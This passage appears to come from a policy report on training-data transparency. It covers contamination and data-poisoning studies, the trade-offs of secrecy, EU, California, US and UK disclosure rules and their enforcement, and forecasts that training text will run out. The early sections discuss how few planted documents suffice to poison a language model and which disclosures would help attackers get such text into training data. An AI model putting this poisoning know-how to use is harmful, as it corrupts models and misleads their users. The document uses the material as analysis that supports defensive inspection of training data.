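
The study of planted documents also offers some support for transfer, because Souly and colleagues reproduced part of their work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers can train further on their own data. This covers only the last stage of training, since customers do not control the earlier ones.

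Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra clean text diluted the effect of leaked tests, and that larger models lost the benefit of the leak sooner. Souly and colleagues, however, found that extra clean text hardly mattered for planted documents. Perhaps a strange phrase that appears nowhere else stays distinct, while ordinary text about mathematics keeps changing how a model handles mathematics problems. A researcher who knew only one of these studies could easily make the wrong prediction about a closed model trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Xiao and Cheng add that reinforcement learning in post-training can hide contamination from detectors, so a detector that works on a simple open model may fail on a commercial one.

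### The case for secrecy and the replies

Some of this information would also help people who want to plant malicious documents in training data. Anthropic argues that they can write plenty of documents, and that their main difficulty is getting those documents into a training set. A list of the websites that a developer crawls most would make this easier, as would an exact description of its filters, because they could write text to pass them.

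Publishing a cleaned training set could also reveal dangerous material that the developer had removed, because anyone could compare the set with Common Crawl and see which pages were missing. Most would be junk, but the missing pages on one hazardous subject might give someone a useful reading list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a search tool makes it easier to find copyrighted, personal or toxic text.

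These are good reasons to withhold some things, but not the total number of tokens or the split between human and synthetic text, which would help forecasters and be no use to someone planting text. The argument about website lists is also weaker than it looks, because several developers already name Common Crawl as a source, and people planting text haven't waited for more detail. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), on a multilingual open model, cites investigations of a Russian network that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data. The TildeOpen team explains how it filters such propaganda, even though the network's operators can read the explanation too.

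Anthropic gave a similar reason for publishing the result about 250 documents. Someone planting documents has to choose the text before the developer inspects the data, so Anthropic thinks publicity helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders have this advantage only if somebody inspects the data, which is a reason to let more people inspect it.

Developers could give access to vetted researchers without publishing anything. The amount of access could depend on the question:

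| Question | Smallest access that would help | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Did a test leak? | a search that returns only the number of matches | whether the developer kept or removed a given text |
| Did the model copy a passage? | a search that returns the matching documents | copyrighted and personal text |
| What taught the model a behaviour? | free searching of the whole set, along with the model | almost everything in the set |
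| Do findings on open models transfer? | token counts by source and language | the developer's mix of sources |

The first kind of access would take few resources to provide and would let researchers answer the question that matters most for published scores. The third would be hard to arrange safely, but Anthropic's exercise suggests it would be the most useful for investigating a misbehaving model.

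If the developer vets the researchers, it can exclude those likely to cause it trouble, and other scientists can't repeat the work to check it. A developer might also prefer to hand over a sample meant to be representative, as Anthropic did in its exercise. A random 1% of the documents would show fairly well which languages and subjects a training set covers, but it would contain only two or three of 250 planted documents, and an investigator would have little reason to notice them.

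## Judging whether a disclosure rule works

Few developers are likely to let outside researchers search their training data unless a law makes them. Europe and California already require developers to publish something about that data. Whether such a rule works depends on what the reader wants to know, which is usually one of four things:

- Did the developer use this work? An author needs the answer before she can ask for payment or sue.
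- Where did the data come from? Researchers and customers want to know which sources shaped the model and how the developer got them.
- How much was there? Anyone forecasting data scarcity needs the number of tokens and the share that people wrote.
- Is the statement true? Without a way to check, the other three answers depend on trust.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches each aim of disclosure laws with the least disclosure that would achieve it. A general description is enough to show what kinds of sources a developer used. The owner of a particular work needs a yes-or-no search of the training set to learn whether the developer used it, and no current policy requires developers to offer one.

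The table scores the EU's AI Act, California's AB 2013 (a 2024 law on training data), the UK's data protection law and the TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress. The scores are a judgement, with 2 for a full answer, 1 for a partial answer and 0 for no answer.

| | Did the developer use this work? | Where did the data come from? | How much was there? | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
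| EU AI Act | 0: answers are voluntary | 1: public datasets and top websites, little on private data | 1: three wide ranges | 1: fines and demands for documents |
| California's AB 2013 | 0: no way to ask | 1: a general description in any format | 1: ranges allowed | 0: no agency in charge |
| UK data protection law | 1: people can ask about their personal data | 1: personal data only | 0 | 1: a regulator reviews developers |
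| TRAIN Act (bill) | 2: owners could demand records | 0 | 0 | 1: a penalty for not answering |

No law in force scores 2 on any question.

### Enforcement in Europe

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Older models need a summary by 2 August 2027, and their developers may leave gaps in it if they explain them. A developer that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million.

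For most of the year without enforcement, the largest developers published no summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) suggested that the companies were exploiting the lack of enforcement, and pointed out that small teams had complied. Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family came eight months late and only weeks before fines became possible. The threat of fines probably explains why so many summaries appeared that summer, but it did little to improve their quality, since most still get a C or D from the AI Accountability Lab.

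The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

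Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Others went to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv reported that more than 30 firms were asked about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about 10 firms had received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv's figure is therefore probably the total for both groups.

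A request for information doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. It can also test the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in Europe. On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies. The AI Accountability Lab still describes the investigation as under way.

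So far, the copyright requests seem aimed at developers that published nothing or stopped talking to the Commission, so a developer with a vague summary may have escaped them. The lab lists 14 missing summaries for Google models, more than for any other company, although Google may consider some of those models covered by a family summary. Under the Commission's notice, one document may cover several models only if their separate summaries would have identical content.

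### The choice not to check individual works

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rule, checks whether a developer has filled in the form correctly. It has ruled out a "work-by-work assessment", so it won't find out whether a given novel or article was in the training set. A copyright owner who wants to know has to use mediation or the courts.

The Commission bases this choice on the AI Act, which calls for a summary that is comprehensive but not technically detailed. The choice is also practical, because no regulator could review the copyright status of every page in a training set as large as Grok 4's. By the middle estimate, that set would hold about 20 billion web pages of average length.

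The Commission recommends that developers tell website owners, on request, whether they collected and used material from a site missing from the published list. This is the closest the European rule comes to answering an author's question, but it is voluntary. It was also meant to cover gaps in the list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't published a list at all, so every website owner depends on the developer's goodwill.

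In a Hungarian case, for example, Like Company, which claims rights in online news articles, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The Hungarian court sent questions to the EU's top court, the Court of Justice. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* describes the case as the Court of Justice's first on generative AI and copyright. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, a senior adviser whose opinions don't bind the court, gave his view in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). In his view, nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the company's articles, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible.

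He reached a different view on the chatbot's answers, presuming that Gemini had used the articles. Anyone can compare a chatbot's answer with a news story, but only the developer can inspect the training set. A rule requiring developers to tell owners whether their work was in the training set would have settled the factual point that stopped the training questions. Google's present summary would not have helped, because it names no text dataset and describes websites only by type.

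### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI that Californians can use must post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary has to cover the sources, the number of data points (ranges are allowed), how the developer processed the data, and whether the data is synthetic, personal, copyrighted, bought or licensed. This is stricter than the European form in requiring developers to address copyright directly. But a developer can fully answer that question by saying that some of the data is protected by copyright, and an author can't learn from that answer whether her own book was used.

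OpenAI and Google have both posted statements, but California has no standard form, so readers can't easily compare the companies' answers. Shen and colleagues write that the state's privacy notices had the same problem and that critics called them "functionally useless".

Enforcement is also weak. The law assigns no agency to check developers' statements. The state's attorney general could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue too, but only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, not because it trained on their work. They can win an order to comply or get money back, but not a penalty.

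Disclosing training data can cost a developer far more than the penalty for hiding it. Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion, while California's maximum penalty for one violation is $2,500. Even the EU's 3% fine would exceed that settlement only for a company with more than $50 billion in annual turnover. The comparison is imperfect because the settlement concerned pirated books, and a developer with legally obtained data faces less risk. But the laws most need to reach the developers with the most to hide, who also have the strongest reason to be vague.

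xAI sued California at the end of December 2025, just before the law took effect. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak, both in breach of the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That ruling concerned only a temporary halt, so it didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

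### Bills in Congress and supervision in the UK

The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024 would have required developers, before releasing a model, to send the US Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works used to train it. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Copyright applies as soon as someone writes something, so the summary would have had to cover almost every web page in the training data, which would have made it either extremely long or vague.

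The TRAIN Act, which senators reintroduced in 2025, would instead help copyright owners find out whether a developer used their work. An owner who believes in good faith that a developer did so could get a subpoena for records that identify the work. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. This would fully answer that question, but only for copyright owners and only one request at a time. The bill wouldn't reveal the size of a training set. It too will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

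In a consultation opened in December 2024, the UK government favoured letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. In March 2026 it said it no longer had a preferred option.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has made more progress with individual companies. It spent two years examining how leading developers use personal data, and ten of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have made changes or promised to. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* notes that xAI is not among the ten and faces an investigation.

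The ICO found that many developers didn't know well enough whether their training sets contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. This is a problem for every disclosure rule, since a developer can't truthfully report what it hasn't checked. Developers also struggle to answer people who ask about their own data, because one person's data is hard to find in a huge dataset. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that developers often spread privacy information over several documents and worded it vaguely, for example by saying that training data "may incidentally include personal data".

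The UK approach secured commitments from named companies, which a public form can't do by itself. But outsiders see only what the regulator and the companies choose to publish, and most of the changes are still promises.

### Trade secrets against usable answers

Developers can make a reasonable case that a list of websites is valuable. A rival can crawl the web too, but it doesn't know which sites supplied the most text after filtering. The developer may have spent a lot of money on experiments to find out, and the list that the European rule requires would save a rival some of that work. A developer might also have found sources that nobody else uses, and once it publishes their names it can't make them secret again.

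This case is weaker than it looks. Crawlers such as GPTBot identify themselves to the websites they visit, so site owners and the network companies that handle their traffic can already see much of where they go. They can't see what the developer kept, but the form doesn't require the list to be in order of size, so a developer could publish it alphabetically and a rival would learn only that each site was in the top tenth.

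The Commission addresses the trade-secret problem by requiring more detail about public sources than about private ones. This is a sensible way to divide the risk, and it keeps the burden low for small developers. But it depends on developers being specific about their public sources, and the largest developers have left out the list of websites that the Commission requires.

A summary that names only types of website is almost useless to authors and publishers. If a news site told AI crawlers to stay away in 2024, its owner needs to know the crawler's name, the dates of collection and whether the site was in the data to check whether a developer obeyed. The AI Accountability Lab found that some developers, such as Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so owners couldn't block them. It also noted that none of the sources at issue in AI lawsuits appeared in the summaries. In March 2026 the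 European Parliament voted for new rules to protect creative works (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026).

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve the form:

- The AI Accountability Lab wants the version of each Common Crawl snapshot, definite statements instead of "may", and summaries that people can find without following a trail of links.
- Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* describes a blueprint that asked for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets, where the Commission accepted broad ranges.
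- Shen and colleagues want a common format, a single website for all filings and a named agency with enough money to enforce the rule.

Forecasters would also need the number of distinct tokens, the number of tokens processed and the share of synthetic text. Developers could disclose these three figures in one line without revealing any source.

A developer would reveal less by giving owners a yes-or-no answer about whether it used their text than by publishing a list of its sources. A website's owner could prove control of the site by placing a file on it, as owners already do for other online services, and the developer would then say whether it had used any of the site's text. Each owner would learn only about her own site, and even large groups of publishers that pooled their answers would see only their own part of the data. The search would be harder to design for books and articles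 that appear on many sites, and a developer would have to decide how much copied wording counts as a match.

### Who checks the answers

A better form would still depend on the developer's honesty. Shen and colleagues compare training-data summaries with American nutrition labels. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the responsible agencies later gave up random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than food because outsiders can't buy a training set and test it, as an inspector can with a packet of food.

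The same method could work if a regulator had access. An auditor who drew 10,000 documents at random from a training set could estimate the share from any one source to within about one percentage point. The documents could stay on the developer's computers. But a sample can't reveal a dataset that the developer left out of what it showed the auditor. Finding hidden data would take purchase records, software logs or an employee willing to report it. The AI Office has opened complaints and whistleblower tools, which may be more useful than any test of the finished model.

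A true and detailed statement may also fail to change what developers do. When American law began to require labels for sesame, some food companies reported more sesame in their products because over-reporting was less risky. An AI developer could similarly declare that its data may contain everything. Customers also can't punish bad practice if every good model relies on the same kinds of source.

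### Scarcity as an argument for policy

Developers also defend their access to copyrighted text by citing how much they need. In evidence published in January 2024, OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Forecasts that training text will run out around 2028 seem to strengthen the case for a copyright exception, since requiring permission would further reduce the supply.

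The forecast partly supports this argument. A permission-first rule that removed nine-tenths of the usable text would bring the full-use date forward by more than two and a half years, or by nearly six if training sets keep growing as slowly as those of recent open-weight models.

The forecast already includes text whose owners haven't agreed to training, so an exception would not push the date beyond 2028, only keep it from coming sooner. The forecast also can't show whether authors should be paid, because a law that let developers use everything but made them pay would have the same effect on the stock of text as an exception without payment.

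Scarcity doesn't seem to strengthen the case for a licensing market, even though owners can charge more for something that is running out. Paying people to type as much new text as the publishers' case against OpenAI covers would cost only about $36 million, so a developer that wanted only volume would have no reason to pay more for that much text. Anthropic's settlement works out at about $3,100 per book, or $22,000 per million tokens, which is nearly seven times the cost of new typing. Legal risk and quality can explain such prices, but a shortage of tokens can't. Publishers who base their prices on the forecasts may be disappointed if developers find a cheaper source of text.

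Supporters of public data libraries, in which governments or universities would collect text that anyone may use, can make a similar argument, but even a library of 100 million books would delay the full-use date by less than two months. A better argument is that the public could answer all four questions about such a library, because its catalogue would show which works it held, where they came from and how large the collection was, and anyone could check. It would also give small developers access to books that large companies can afford to buy and scan.

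All three arguments rely on a date that could plausibly be 2026 or 2032, and part of that uncertainty comes from the developers' secrecy. A developer that tells lawmakers it is running short of text knows how much it has used, so lawmakers could ask for that number, and for the share that people wrote, before they change the law based on a forecast.
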